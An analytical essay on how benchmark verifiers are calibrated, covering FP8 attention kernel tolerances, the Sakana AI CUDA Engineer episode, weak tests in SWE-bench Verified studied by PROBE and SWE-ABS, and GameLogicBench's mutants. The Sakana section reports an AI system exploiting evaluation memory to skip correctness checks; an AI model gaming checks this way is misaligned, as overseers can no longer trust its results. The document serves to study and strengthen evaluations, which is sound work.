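Veit warns against setting a tolerance by copying the measured error of an existing kernel. This would be circular, because any less accurate kernel would fail by construction. He says he derived the 0.5% tolerance from the 6.25% rounding unit of FP8, given that softmax does not greatly magnify errors in its input and that intermediate sums in FP32 add almost no error.

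These premises don't support a tolerance of 0.5%. They imply that the later steps add little to the FP8 rounding error, but not that they reduce it, so the final error should be around 6%, about twelve times the tolerance. Elsewhere in the paper, Veit's general advice is to use a small multiple of the format's rounding unit, which would give a tolerance of at least 6.25% for FP8.

Rounding errors partly cancel in an average, which could narrow the gap, though he doesn't make this argument. Averaging about 150 independent errors of similar size would shrink them roughly twelvefold, but this doesn't hold when a few weights dominate.

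The other argument is that the inputs are already in FP8 when the contract applies. The kernel and the reference then start from the same rounded numbers, so the comparison excludes the error from rounding the inputs. *ZYFA* (2026), a study of FP8 attention on AMD chips, compares kernels this way for that reason.

However, FlashAttention-3 in FP8 also has to round the weights to FP8 before multiplying them by the values. Suppose two keys have exponentials of 1 and 0.53, and both values are 1. The correct output is 1. FP8 has no number between 0.5 and 0.5625, so 0.53 becomes 0.5. The kernel divides by the sum of the unrounded exponentials and returns 1.5 / 1.53, or about 0.98. This 2% error is four times the tolerance, so the good implementation would break the contract on this input even though it computes the softmax in FP32.

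The BF16 tolerance is also too tight. The rounding unit of BF16 is 0.39%, so storing a correct result in BF16 can cause an error almost four times the permitted 0.1%. The contract doesn't specify the output format, but a kernel that takes BF16 inputs and returns BF16 outputs would fail even if its arithmetic were exact.

FlashAttention-3's published FP8 error would not meet the 0.5% tolerance either. Veit quotes a relative error of 0.23% from the paper and describes his tolerance as leaving some slack, but the paper's section on numerical error gives a root-mean-square error of 0.0091 for FP8. This error is absolute, but we can compare it with the tolerance because the test's values had a typical size of about 1.05, and averaging them cannot make the outputs typically larger. If every output were within 0.5% of the reference, the root-mean-square error would be at most about 0.0052.

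Shah and colleagues' figure includes the error from rounding the inputs to FP8, so the comparison doesn't test the contract directly. If the contract counts that error, FlashAttention-3 fails on these inputs. If it doesn't, the published figure can't show whether FlashAttention-3 passes, and someone would have to run the good implementation through the protocol, as three-state calibration requires.

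### How large an error the measurement can detect

Veit measured how one of his checks performs on known errors, but for matrix multiplication rather than attention. He used Freivalds' algorithm, which checks a claimed product *C* of two matrices *A* and *B* without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random vector *r* and compares *Cr* with *A*(*Br*). In exact arithmetic, each round catches a wrong product at least half the time, so twenty rounds would miss a wrong product less than once in a million times.

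Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even when the product is correct, so the check needs a threshold. Veit changed one number in a correct FP32 product by various amounts and ran the twenty-round check 40 times per amount on each of three chips.

| Size of the error, relative to the threshold | Apple M5 | AMD MI300X | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
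| 1.0 | 60% | 82% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The one-in-a-million guarantee does not help with errors below the threshold, where the check caught none. At the threshold, the detection rate varied between runs, and for larger matrices it was 50% on the AMD chip and 47.5% on the NVIDIA chip. The 100% detection rates are uncertain, because 40 detections in 40 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 91%. Veit also ran a stricter forty-round version of the check on 500 correct products, and it rejected none.

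The curve shows why the size of the bad implementation's error matters. If the error were ten times the threshold, the implementation would fail every time and the calibration would succeed, but this would be no evidence that the check catches an error of 1.1 times the threshold. If the error were half the threshold, the implementation would always pass, even if its code clearly broke the rules.

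A tester should therefore report how far the bad implementation exceeds the tolerance, and preferably test several bad implementations with errors of different sizes. This is easy with the FP16 softmax, because changing the scores changes its error. If the protocol rejects it at scores of 30, that shows only that the protocol catches weight errors of about three times the tolerance, and only if those errors carry through to the output.

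### The Sakana AI kernels

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write faster kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside analysts could not confirm them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana then admitted the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

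The Scaling Intelligence Lab describes an exploit of this kind, in which a kernel does nothing and the evaluation code reads its output from memory that still holds the reference implementation's answer. Running a do-nothing kernel as the baseline could reveal this fault before an AI system exploits it.

In a September 2025 follow-up, Lange and colleagues, most of them at Sakana, ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and obtained an average speedup of 3.13 times. After they excluded tasks that they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49 times.

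Veit presents this as a case of kernels that are correct on the tested input shapes (matrix dimensions) and silently wrong on others. He writes a contract, a version of his class C-CMP-03, that requires tests on shapes outside the benchmark. He also outlines a bad implementation, a kernel with a fast, correct path for the benchmark's shapes and a broken path for the rest. This kernel would pass a test suite that uses only the benchmark's shapes.

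He quotes both speedups correctly, but the drop between them does not measure failures on other shapes. Lange and colleagues excluded 88 of the 200 tasks. According to their appendix, they flagged 74 at least partly because the original code was inefficient, which made large speedups easy. Most of the other flags concern outputs that were too small, too uniform or barely dependent on the input.

For example, one task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix. The original code does the full multiplication, while an AI-written kernel ran 51 times faster by scaling each row instead. In another task, the last steps include the softmax of a single number, which is always 1, and a kernel that hard-coded the 1 ran 124 times faster. Both shortcuts are mathematically equivalent to the original code, so the speedups reflect the tasks more than any failure to detect wrong answers.

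Nine of the excluded tasks had a fault that a baseline would expose. All their outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, and KernelBench accepted differences of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed.

The paper contains what appears to be a shape-dependent bug that Lange and colleagues don't mention. The fast diagonal kernel processes columns in blocks of 128. If the number of columns is not a multiple of 128, the printed code writes zeros past the end of each row, where the next row begins in memory. With 100 columns, it could erase the first 28 numbers of the next row. KernelBench tested each task on only one input configuration, so it could not catch a bug like this. Testing the kernel on a matrix with 100 columns would probably catch it.

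Lange and colleagues' own benchmark, robust-kbench, tests correctness on several input sizes. They also tried some of their optimized kernels on new shapes, but they report only speed. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while those for a more complex operation kept it.

### What Veit ran and what he only described

*Kernel Contracts* defines twelve classes of contract, covering precision, the order of operations, changes introduced by compilers, and exceptional values such as infinity. Veit requires three-state calibration for every contract, but he reports no calibration results for C-FA3-NUM or any of the twelve classes. He describes all three programs only for C-FA3-NUM and C-PRC-01. The matrix-multiplication check is the only one he tried on known correct and incorrect results.

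Running the three programs would probably have exposed faults in some of the contracts. C-FA3-SHAPE, the contract for FlashAttention-3's input shapes, describes a violation in which the kernel silently returns wrong output when *d* is 96. But its protocol tests nine other values of *d*, so an implementation with this fault would pass. The protocol also accepts a kernel that "raises or silently fails" on unsupported values, although silent failure is the violation.

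Other contracts include an option that no kernel can violate. In C-ORD-02, a kernel's author can declare that the kernel doesn't guarantee repeatable results, and Veit notes in the sample code that any kernel then satisfies the contract. In C-EXC-02, which covers reading outside the bounds of an array, declaring the behavior "undefined" has the same effect. No bad implementation can exist under these options, so they don't meet Veit's requirement that every contract have one.

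## SWE-bench Verified: tests checked only against the original code and the accepted fix

Veit described bad implementations for some of his numerical contracts but didn't run them. SWE-bench tests whether AI agents can fix real software bugs. Its builders originally ran each task's tests on only the original code and the fix that the project's developers accepted. In 2026 two research teams added wrong versions of the accepted fixes, and many of these wrong versions passed the tests.

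### How a task qualifies

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the rule. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change, in one of twelve open-source Python projects. A developer resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed set of edits that included both a fix and tests. The benchmark uses two groups of tests:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and pass after the fix. They check whether a patch (a set of edits) resolves the issue.
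- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix. They check whether a patch breaks anything else.

The agent receives the issue and the original code but not these tests. Its patch must pass both groups.

| Program | FAIL_TO_PASS | PASS_TO_PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the original code | fail | pass |
| Bad: a plausible wrong fix | not tried | not tried |
| Good: the accepted fix | pass | pass |

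Running the tests on the original code and the accepted fix exposes tests that always pass or always fail, but it doesn't show whether the tests would catch a patch that handles only the example in the issue.

One of OpenAI's examples of a good task has this weakness. A function in SymPy, an algebra library, crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The pull request added one line to the tests to check the same expression. A patch that recognized this expression and returned a stored answer would pass that check. The reviewer still gave the tests the best possible grade, because they would accept every correct solution.

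The rule also allows tests that are too strict. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue describes a function that ignores its `copy` setting. The test requires a warning in the exact words the developers settled on in a discussion the agent can't see. The accepted fix passes because its author wrote that wording.

Other developers use the same rule to build training tasks. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes one such pipeline and acknowledges that the rule "does not by itself guarantee semantic faithfulness" between the instructions and the tests. Mistakes do more harm in training, where accepting wrong code rewards the model for writing it.

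### What the human reviewers looked for

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the FAIL_TO_PASS tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or 3 on either question, as well as tasks with other major problems.

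| Result of the review | Share of the 1,699 tasks |
|---|---|
| Issue too vague | 38.3% |
| Tests may reject valid solutions | 61.1% |
| Discarded for any reason | 68.3% |

This left about 540 tasks. OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

Both questions are mainly about false rejections. Reviewers could report tests that were easy to game, but only in a free-form comment. OpenAI focused on false rejections because it believed that SWE-bench was underestimating its models and wanted to remove tasks that no one could fairly be expected to solve.

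OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked behavior that the issue didn't mention. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

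The audit was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong patches. Such tests make a task easier to pass, and OpenAI selected tasks that its model often failed.

### PROBE: wrong versions of the accepted fix

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Probe to Generate*. Their system, PROBE, makes altered versions of each accepted fix and runs the existing tests on them. An altered version that passes every test is a "survivor". A survivor that also breaks the contract is the bad implementation that the task lacked.

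PROBE makes variants in two ways, and both change only the code around the fix:

- **Rule-based variants** each contain one small edit, such as changing `==` to `!=` or replacing a condition with `False`. PROBE has 32 kinds of edit and makes ten attempts at each kind wherever the code allows it.
- **Model-written variants** come from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. It receives the issue, the accepted fix and the tests, and writes ten versions that look like a developer's slightly wrong attempt and are likely to pass.

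Rule-based variants survived on 50 tasks and model-written ones on 380. Together they covered 385 of the 500 tasks, or 77%.

The 77% figure comes from a model that could read the tests and was trying to get around them. SWE-bench agents can't see the hidden tests, so an ordinary wrong attempt would not necessarily pass on that many tasks. The rule-based edits, which were made without regard to the tests, survived on only 10% of tasks.

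Two of the researchers examined 77 of the affected tasks to find out why the variants passed. In 43 tasks, the tests covered too few inputs. In 15, they missed a code path that the fix had also changed. In 13, they checked the result too loosely, and in 6 they did not account for the program's environment, such as a password already stored on the system. One of the loose tests comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The fix makes a loop over a document's pages return `Page` objects, but the test converts the results to a list and compares only the contents, so a variant that returns the raw contents also passes.

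### How PROBE decides that a survivor is wrong

Before running the tests, PROBE discards variants that differ from the fix only in comments, formatting, names or messages. GPT-5-mini also screens out variants it judges equivalent to the fix. These steps are meant to leave only variants that behave differently from the fix, but such a variant can still meet the contract.

PROBE addresses this when it writes new tests. The model receives a survivor and decides whether its behavior violates the purpose of the fix or is a valid alternative. For a violation, it writes tests to expose the difference. PROBE keeps a test only if:

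- the accepted fix passes it
- at least one survivor fails it
- rewritten versions of the fix that behave identically also pass it
- the model judges that it doesn't depend on details of the fix's implementation.

The model wrote 1,316 candidate tests for 236 tasks, and PROBE kept 1,014 of them, for 211 tasks.

The 211 tasks, 42% of the benchmark, are stronger evidence of weak tests than the full 385. For each of them, a test exists that the fix passes and a survivor fails, so the two programs behave differently. On the other 174 tasks, the survivors may be equivalent to the fix, or the model may have failed to write a usable test. Any remaining equivalent variants would inflate the 77% figure, although Li and colleagues suggest they would make the analysis more conservative.

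The researchers then ran the new tests on patches from ten leading agents. The tests rejected 329 patches that SWE-bench had accepted, between 21 and 45 per agent. Scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points, averaging 6.6. Two further runs of the whole procedure gave average drops of 6.2 and 7.1 points. The two leading agents stayed tied for first place, but Atlassian's Rovo Dev fell from joint fifth to eighth.

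In one Django task, an artificial variant led to a test that caught a real mistake. The accepted fix changes the output of `escape`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page, and updates `urlize`, which turns web addresses into links, to handle the new format. The original tests check only `escape`, so a variant that PROBE made by altering the logic in `urlize` passed them. PROBE then wrote a test that runs both functions. The agent Trae had updated only `escape`, and its patch passed the original tests but failed the new one.

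### SWE-ABS: more tests and larger drops

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the same benchmark in two stages, using GPT-5.

In the first stage, the model writes extra tests for the issue and revises any that seem tied to the accepted fix. The system then identifies the lines of code that affect the fix or depend on it. If the tests don't run all of those lines, the model adds tests that run the rest.

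In the second stage of SWE-ABS, the model writes up to two variants of the fix per task that are meant to be wrong but still pass the tests. A majority vote of three model judgments determines whether each variant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the fix. If a wrong variant passes (a false acceptance), the model adds a test to catch it. If an equivalent variant fails (a false rejection), the model loosens the test that rejected it.

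The researchers collected 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), including at least one patch on each of 251 of the 500 tasks. The average score fell by 14.6 points, and all 30 agents changed rank.

Wrong variants account for only part of this effect:

| Tests added | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Average drop in score |
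|---|---|---|
| Extra tests for the issue | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Also tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Also tests based on variants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Asking a capable model for more tests produced about 70% of the final drop before any variants were used. The variants added 53 tasks and about 3.3 points.

Five of the agents appear near the top of both studies' results, which allows a direct comparison:

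| Agent | Original score | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

SWE-ABS lowers each score about twice as much as PROBE does. TRAE stays ahead of live-SWE-agent under PROBE, but under SWE-ABS it falls from first to fifth of the 30 agents and live-SWE-agent takes first place. Because the two sets of stronger tests produce different rankings, they show that the original ranking was fragile without establishing the correct one.

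Both studies retested only patches that had already passed, so retesting could correct false acceptances but not the false rejections that OpenAI found. Neither lower score is therefore an agent's true success rate.

Yu and colleagues also tried SWE-ABS on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, choosing only tasks that at least one agent had passed. The new tests rejected accepted patches on 97 of them, so difficult tasks can evidently have weak tests too.

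### One surviving variant in detail

One of the SWE-ABS variants comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The task concerns the QDP file format, in which `NO` marks a missing value. QDP is not case-sensitive, but Astropy's code accepted only capitals.

The accepted fix makes two changes. It makes the pattern that recognizes each line ignore case, and it changes the condition that detects missing values. The variant makes the first change correctly but gets the condition wrong:

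```python
# Original code
if v == "NO":

# Surviving variant
if v == "NO" or v == "no":

# Accepted fix
if v.upper() == "NO":
```

The original tests contain only `NO` and `no`, so they never reach the case in which the last two conditions differ:

| Value in the file | Original code | Variant | Accepted fix | In the original tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `NO` | accepted | accepted | accepted | yes |
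| `no` | rejected | accepted | accepted | yes |
| `No` | rejected | rejected | accepted | no |

When the variant reads `No`, its condition is false, so it runs the code for ordinary numbers and fails. Adding either `No` or `nO` to the test values would expose the fault.

Measuring line coverage would not have revealed this gap, because the tests run the faulty condition with both values and get the right answer each time.

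The variant is wrong if the contract covers every mix of capital and small letters. Yu and colleagues include this requirement in their summary of the issue. If the issue itself mentioned only commands, the argument against the variant would depend on the more general point that QDP ignores case.

### Are the survivors really wrong?

Some variants are harmless. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the model generated a detailed explanation of how its variant would mishandle grid lines, but its code matched the accepted fix except for a missing comment. The SWE-ABS judges correctly labelled it as equivalent. Their labels also matched human labels for 98 of 100 randomly chosen variants, so this kind of error probably has little effect on the results.

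A program that differs from the accepted fix in a way the task never specified is harder to judge. For example, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain data. The accepted fix displays the data safely and cuts the text to 42 characters. The issue sets no limit, and the display function's default is 240, but a SWE-ABS test required at most 42 characters, so it rejected correct fixes that used a different limit.

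Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found tests of this kind in 53. They report this as a false-rejection rate of 10.6%, but the 500 include tasks on which the new tests rejected nothing. Of the 251 tasks with a newly rejected patch, 45 (18%) had tests of this kind.

The researchers corrected these tests before calculating their main results. They also report results without the 53 tasks, which reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 (about 15% of all the accepted patches) and the average drop in score from 14.6 to 11.2 points. These lower figures are safer because they don't depend on the corrections, and they still show a large effect.

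Some disputed cases remain among the tests the researchers consider valid. In one Django task, the accepted fix converts a database password to text before passing it to another program. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and failed a new test that uses a whole number as the password. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong because the other program requires text. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention non-text passwords, so an agent could reasonably assume the password was already text. These 25 patches make up only about 1% of the rejections.

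PROBE's safeguards might not catch such cases either. It tries each new test on rewritten versions of the fix, but these keep all of the fix's behavior, including choices that the issue left open. A rewritten pytest fix would still cut the text to 42 characters, so it would pass a test that required that length. The problem would show up only if the test were run on a valid fix that made a different choice.

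Li and colleagues checked 66 of their 329 rejections by hand. They describe every rejected patch as invalid in one part of the paper but mention one ambiguous case in another. Even if only one of the 66 rejections was wrong, the error rate across all the rejections could be as high as about 8%. The people who checked the rejections had also designed the method. Still, many of the rejections are hard to dispute. The Trae patch, for example, left two functions using incompatible formats.

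### How people use the benchmark in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its standing, only partly because of weak tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, citing the false rejections and evidence that models had seen the tasks in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then retracted the recommendation in July after its audit found many broken tasks there too.

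The research organization Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, lists the benchmark as archived because scores have reached the top of the scale. The highest score on its results page, as of September 1, 2026, was 97%, for Claude Opus 5.

That score is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. If Vals AI used all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI called extremely difficult or impossible. The model may have relied on memory. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the accepted fixes or task details, and a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that requires it. Newer models may also be better at guessing what a project's developers would have done.

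Some developers continued to report SWE-bench Verified scores after OpenAI stopped. Ganhotra notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that Anthropic included the benchmark in the release of Claude Opus 4.7 and said in a footnote that some problems showed signs of memorization. The Qwen Team used it in June to compare training methods. By November, developers no longer included it by default. The main results table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which announces a new coding model, lists five other benchmarks but not SWE-bench Verified.

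Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including any hidden requirements in its tests and a separate score for the tasks that reviewers consider sound. OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings in 2024 but, according to Ganhotra, did not publish task-by-task labels from either 2026 audit. Outsiders therefore can't remove the 82 flawed tasks and recalculate the scores.

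Unlike SWE-bench, at least one newer benchmark checks its graders against more than the original code and the accepted fix. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks based on real projects. Before release, each task's grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change with no effect. Nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader must classify correctly.

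## GameLogicBench: one naive solution, many single-fault versions and a second correct one

PROBE and SWE-ABS added wrong fixes to a benchmark that was already widely used. *GameLogicBench*, from Nanjing University, wrote wrong versions and a second correct version of each task's solution before releasing the benchmark in September 2026. It also measured how much the wrong versions had improved its tests.

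The benchmark has 72 tasks in Godot, an open-source engine for video games. In each task, an agent writes the code for part of a game's rules, such as how an enemy finds its way or when a character can jump. A game advances in small steps called ticks, and the verifier checks the rules at every tick because a game can break a rule and still end in a valid state. In one task, an enemy must cross a walled arena without touching a wall. If the enemy clips a corner and then reaches the goal, its final position is right but the code has failed the task.

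The agent can run one example scenario, the preview, as its visible test. The hidden tests use other layouts and sequences of events. The benchmark has 403 hand-designed scenarios, between 2 and 12 per task. Random seeds vary the numbers in them to produce 1,451 test cases.

### A task about climbing steps

One task comes from a real project, a kit for building game characters. The team deleted the code inside the functions that control movement but kept the functions' names and comments. The agent has to write the missing code.

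The instructions require the character to climb steps no taller than a set height when moving in any direction, but not to climb taller obstacles. In the preview, the character approaches one low step from one side. In a hidden scenario, it approaches from the opposite side, and a wall farther along the path is too tall to climb.

The paper doesn't list the wrong versions for this task, but two of them could look like this in simplified form. Suppose the character walks east in the preview.

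```python
# Correct
h = obstacle_height(direction)
if 0 < h <= max_step: climb()

# Looks for steps only to the east
h = obstacle_height(EAST)
if 0 < h <= max_step: climb()

# Ignores the height limit
h = obstacle_height(direction)
if 0 < h: climb()
```

A third wrong version could combine the two faults. All four programs pass the preview:

| Program | Preview | Hidden scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass | pass: climbs the step and stops at the wall |
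| Looks only to the east | pass | fail: gets stuck at the step |
| Ignores the height limit | pass | fail: climbs the wall |
| Both faults | pass | fail: gets stuck at the step |

The program with both faults never reaches the wall. It would fail even if the verifier didn't check the height limit, so only the program whose only fault is ignoring the limit can show that this check works.

### The four calibration programs

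A task enters the benchmark only if four kinds of program produce the right results.

| Name in the benchmark | Role | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Proper solution | good implementation | passes every test case with room to spare |
| Behavior-preserving control | valid alternative that behaves the same way | passes |
| Naive solution | bad implementation | fails |
| Single-capability mutants | mutants that each lack one ability | each fails a scenario designed to expose what it lacks |

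**The proper solution** needs to stay well within the tolerances, because a program that only just passes could fail after an unrelated change to the game. In tasks like the step-climbing one, the proper solution is the project's original code, and the team treats the fact that it passes as direct evidence that the verifier doesn't reject correct code. This evidence is limited, since SWE-bench's accepted fixes also passed their tests, and reviewers still found many tests that could reject other valid fixes.

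The original projects' source code is also public. When the researchers let agents use the internet, four of the five combinations of model and software they tried retrieved some of it, so they block internet access in all scored runs.

**The naive solution** has to be a serious attempt. AI agents built most of the tasks, under instructions that it "must not be carelessly broken code". The solution should be what an experienced engineer would write without understanding the rule in question. Typical errors are planning a route once and never updating it, or counting frames instead of measuring time.

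Under the instructions, a naive solution should work in the preview but must fail in every hidden scenario, and each failure must come from the difficulty that the scenario was designed to test. This is stricter than Veit's calibration, in which a bad implementation could pass two of a task's three hidden checks.

**The mutants** each lose exactly one ability. For example, a builder might delete one of the forces that steer a character, or make the program store a value it should look up at every tick. GameLogicBench reports 666 mutants for the 36 tasks it studies most closely, an average of 18.5 per task.

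GameLogicBench also uses a baseline, which it doesn't count among the four. It replaces the agent's code with a stub that returns random but valid outputs, then checks how the game fails. It keeps only tasks where the stub breaks a rule, such as the required order of events, because this shows that the agent's code implements the rule. If the game only goes badly, for instance because more enemies get through, the task tests how well an agent plays. Shore and Warden's advice to predict how a test will fail has a similar purpose.

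### What the second correct program adds

The behavior-preserving control exposes verifiers that reject correct programs for differing from the proper solution. For example, a verifier that compared each submission with the proper solution's source code would correctly accept the proper solution and reject the naive one and every mutant, but it would also reject every other correct program. *GameLogicBench*'s verifiers don't read source code, but they could have a milder version of the same fault if they check a detail that only one way of writing the program produces.

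*claimcheck* (2026) uses a similar control. It tests whether a judge can tell if a formal specification matches a requirement written in ordinary language. It creates mismatched pairs by damaging one half of a matching pair, so a judge could score well just by spotting signs of damage. To prevent this, it also includes matching pairs in which the specification has been rewritten without changing its meaning. A judge that rejects anything altered gets these wrong.

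A control that behaves exactly like the proper solution can't expose every false rejection, and PROBE's rewritten fixes have the same limitation. The instructions for *GameLogicBench* allow the control to be "a second legal way of implementing the same mechanism", which might behave differently where the rules leave a choice. But *GameLogicBench* otherwise describes the control as having the same observable behavior.

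Two other safeguards partly close this gap. Every rule the verifier enforces must appear in the task's instructions or be discoverable in the project's files. For tasks based on real projects, a separate AI agent lists ambiguous passages, and the task's author decides whether to fix each one.

### Relaxing, hardening and discarding

The team's response to an unexpected calibration result depends on which program caused it:

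- If the proper solution fails, the verifier is too strict and the builder relaxes it.
- If the naive solution passes, the builder makes the task harder, for example by changing a scenario.
- If a mutant passes, the builder adds a check, unless the rules allow what the mutant does. In that case, the builder records the reason.
- If the builder can't fix the problem, the team discards the task.

In the step-climbing task, for example, if the program that checks only to the east passed, the builder could add the scenario with an approach from the opposite direction.

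If the proper solution is wrong, a builder who relaxes the verifier to fit it makes the test accept a bug. A second AI agent partly guards against this by recalculating the important quantities independently. It also reruns all the calibration programs instead of relying on the builder's figures. According to its instructions, reported and measured results had disagreed "more than once in this project".

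The team also rejects some ideas before building the full task. An AI agent writes rough versions of the correct and naive solutions and compares them over a range of settings. The idea goes ahead only if the correct version passes everywhere and the naive one reliably fails. Of about 200 ideas, 122 completed construction, calibration and AI review, and human reviewers admitted 72. The researchers don't report how many tasks failed calibration or how often builders relaxed or hardened a verifier.

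Each program must give identical results in three runs, because calibration would mean little if the same program could pass once and fail the next time. Godot normally updates its navigation maps in the background, and the same command produced delays of two, three or four frames, so the team turned background updates off. Even renaming a scenario invalidates its calibration results, because the name helps determine the scenario's random numbers.

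### Two weaker verifiers

The researchers used the 36 tasks to test two weaker versions of the verifier. One checked only the state of the game at the end of each run. The other checked every tick, but only in the preview scenario.

They ran both on the mutants and on submissions from 20 combinations of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets a model work as an agent. Across the 36 tasks, the full verifier failed 488 of the 720 submissions.

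| | End state only | Preview only |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants accepted | 236 of 666 (35.4%) | 508 of 666 (76.3%) |
| Tasks in which a mutant passed | 34 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Failed submissions accepted | 64 of 488 (13.1%) | 418 of 488 (85.7%) |
| Submissions passed in total | 41% | 90% |

The full verifier passed 32% of the submissions, so using only the preview would have almost tripled the average score.

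In the step-climbing task, a character that walks off an edge must wait a tenth of a second, or six ticks at 60 ticks per second, before gravity takes effect. A character that drops immediately can land on the same floor and finish in the same place, so only a check during the fall would catch the mistake.

The preview results support Veit's choice of bad implementation, a program that passes the visible test but breaks the rules elsewhere. Most of the agents' failed submissions and most of the mutants were programs of this kind. The other 158 mutants failed even in the preview, where an agent could have noticed the problem.

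The share of mutants that a weak test accepts is a poor estimate of the share of wrong submissions it will accept. Checking only the end state let through 35% of the mutants but 13% of the failed submissions, probably because a failed submission often has several faults, any of which may show in the end state, while a mutant has only one. When the preview was the only test, failed submissions passed more often than mutants, probably because the agents had already used it to debug their code.

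### What the mutants found

GameLogicBench also ran the 666 mutants against the original verifiers for the same 36 tasks. These verifiers had been built without using mutants, and they accepted 127 of them (19%). The accepted mutants revealed 24 missing checks in 19 tasks. The proper solutions and the behavior-preserving controls still passed after these checks were added.

If the original verifiers had already rejected the naive solutions, then in 19 of 36 tasks the baseline, bad implementation and good implementation used in three-state calibration could all have given the expected results even though the verifier lacked at least one check. That would directly measure what a single bad implementation misses.

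The researchers don't say whether this was the case. Their conclusion that validating a verifier with "only correct solutions" leaves gaps suggests that nobody had run the naive solutions on the original verifiers. But their construction instructions require the naive solution to fail, and they don't mention an exception for this experiment.

The original verifiers would probably have rejected most of the naive solutions, because they caught 81% of the mutants and a naive solution usually has more than one fault. A naive solution would have revealed a missing check only by passing a scenario or failing it for an unexpected reason. Testing with a single bad implementation would therefore probably have left close to all 24 missing checks undiscovered. Running the original verifiers on the naive solutions would settle the question.

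The experiment may also understate what mutants can find. The instructions for most tasks call for temporary single-fault programs at the planning stage, one for each source of difficulty. If the team followed these instructions when it built the original verifiers, it had already used programs much like mutants to design the scenarios.

The 666 mutants can't reveal every missing check either, because the same AI agent writes a task's verifier and all its calibration programs. If the agent overlooks a requirement, it probably won't write a check for that requirement or a mutant that breaks it.

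### Why so few scores changed

The researchers compared results before and after the repair for nine models, each with two scaffolds. Only three outcomes changed, all from pass to fail. They involved two tasks, and each came from a different model.

The researchers don't give the total number of outcomes. If each of the 18 combinations attempted all 36 tasks once, there were 648, and the repair changed about 0.5% of them. Only passes could change, so if these combinations passed about 32% of the time, as the 20 combinations did, the repair removed about 1.4% of their passes. By comparison, SWE-ABS rejected about 20% of the patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted, although many of its new tests did not come from wrong variants.

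A missing check affects a score only when a submission breaks the unchecked rule and passes everything else. About two-thirds of the submissions failed anyway, which left relatively few for the new checks to catch. The original verifiers were also fairly thorough, because they ran several scenarios per task and checked every tick. SWE-bench, by contrast, relied on tests that developers had written alongside one particular fix.

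GameLogicBench describes the gaps as "large enough to change benchmark outcomes", which is true, but the changes are smaller than the variation between runs. When three models attempted the benchmark three times each, the standard deviation of their scores was about 4 percentage points, or two to three tasks out of 72. For someone comparing these models, repeating the runs would have been more useful than adding mutants.

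The missing checks can still do harm. The highest score on the full benchmark was 53%, for Claude Opus 5. As agents improve, more submissions will get everything else right, so a missing check could decide more of the results, although better agents may also break fewer rules. The gaps would matter even more if developers used the tasks for training.

### The cost of more mutants

GameLogicBench doesn't report how much work it took to write the mutants or how much compute it took to run them. Running them probably takes little, because the verifier doesn't call a language model. With about 20 test cases per task, running all 666 mutants once takes roughly 13,000 short simulations.

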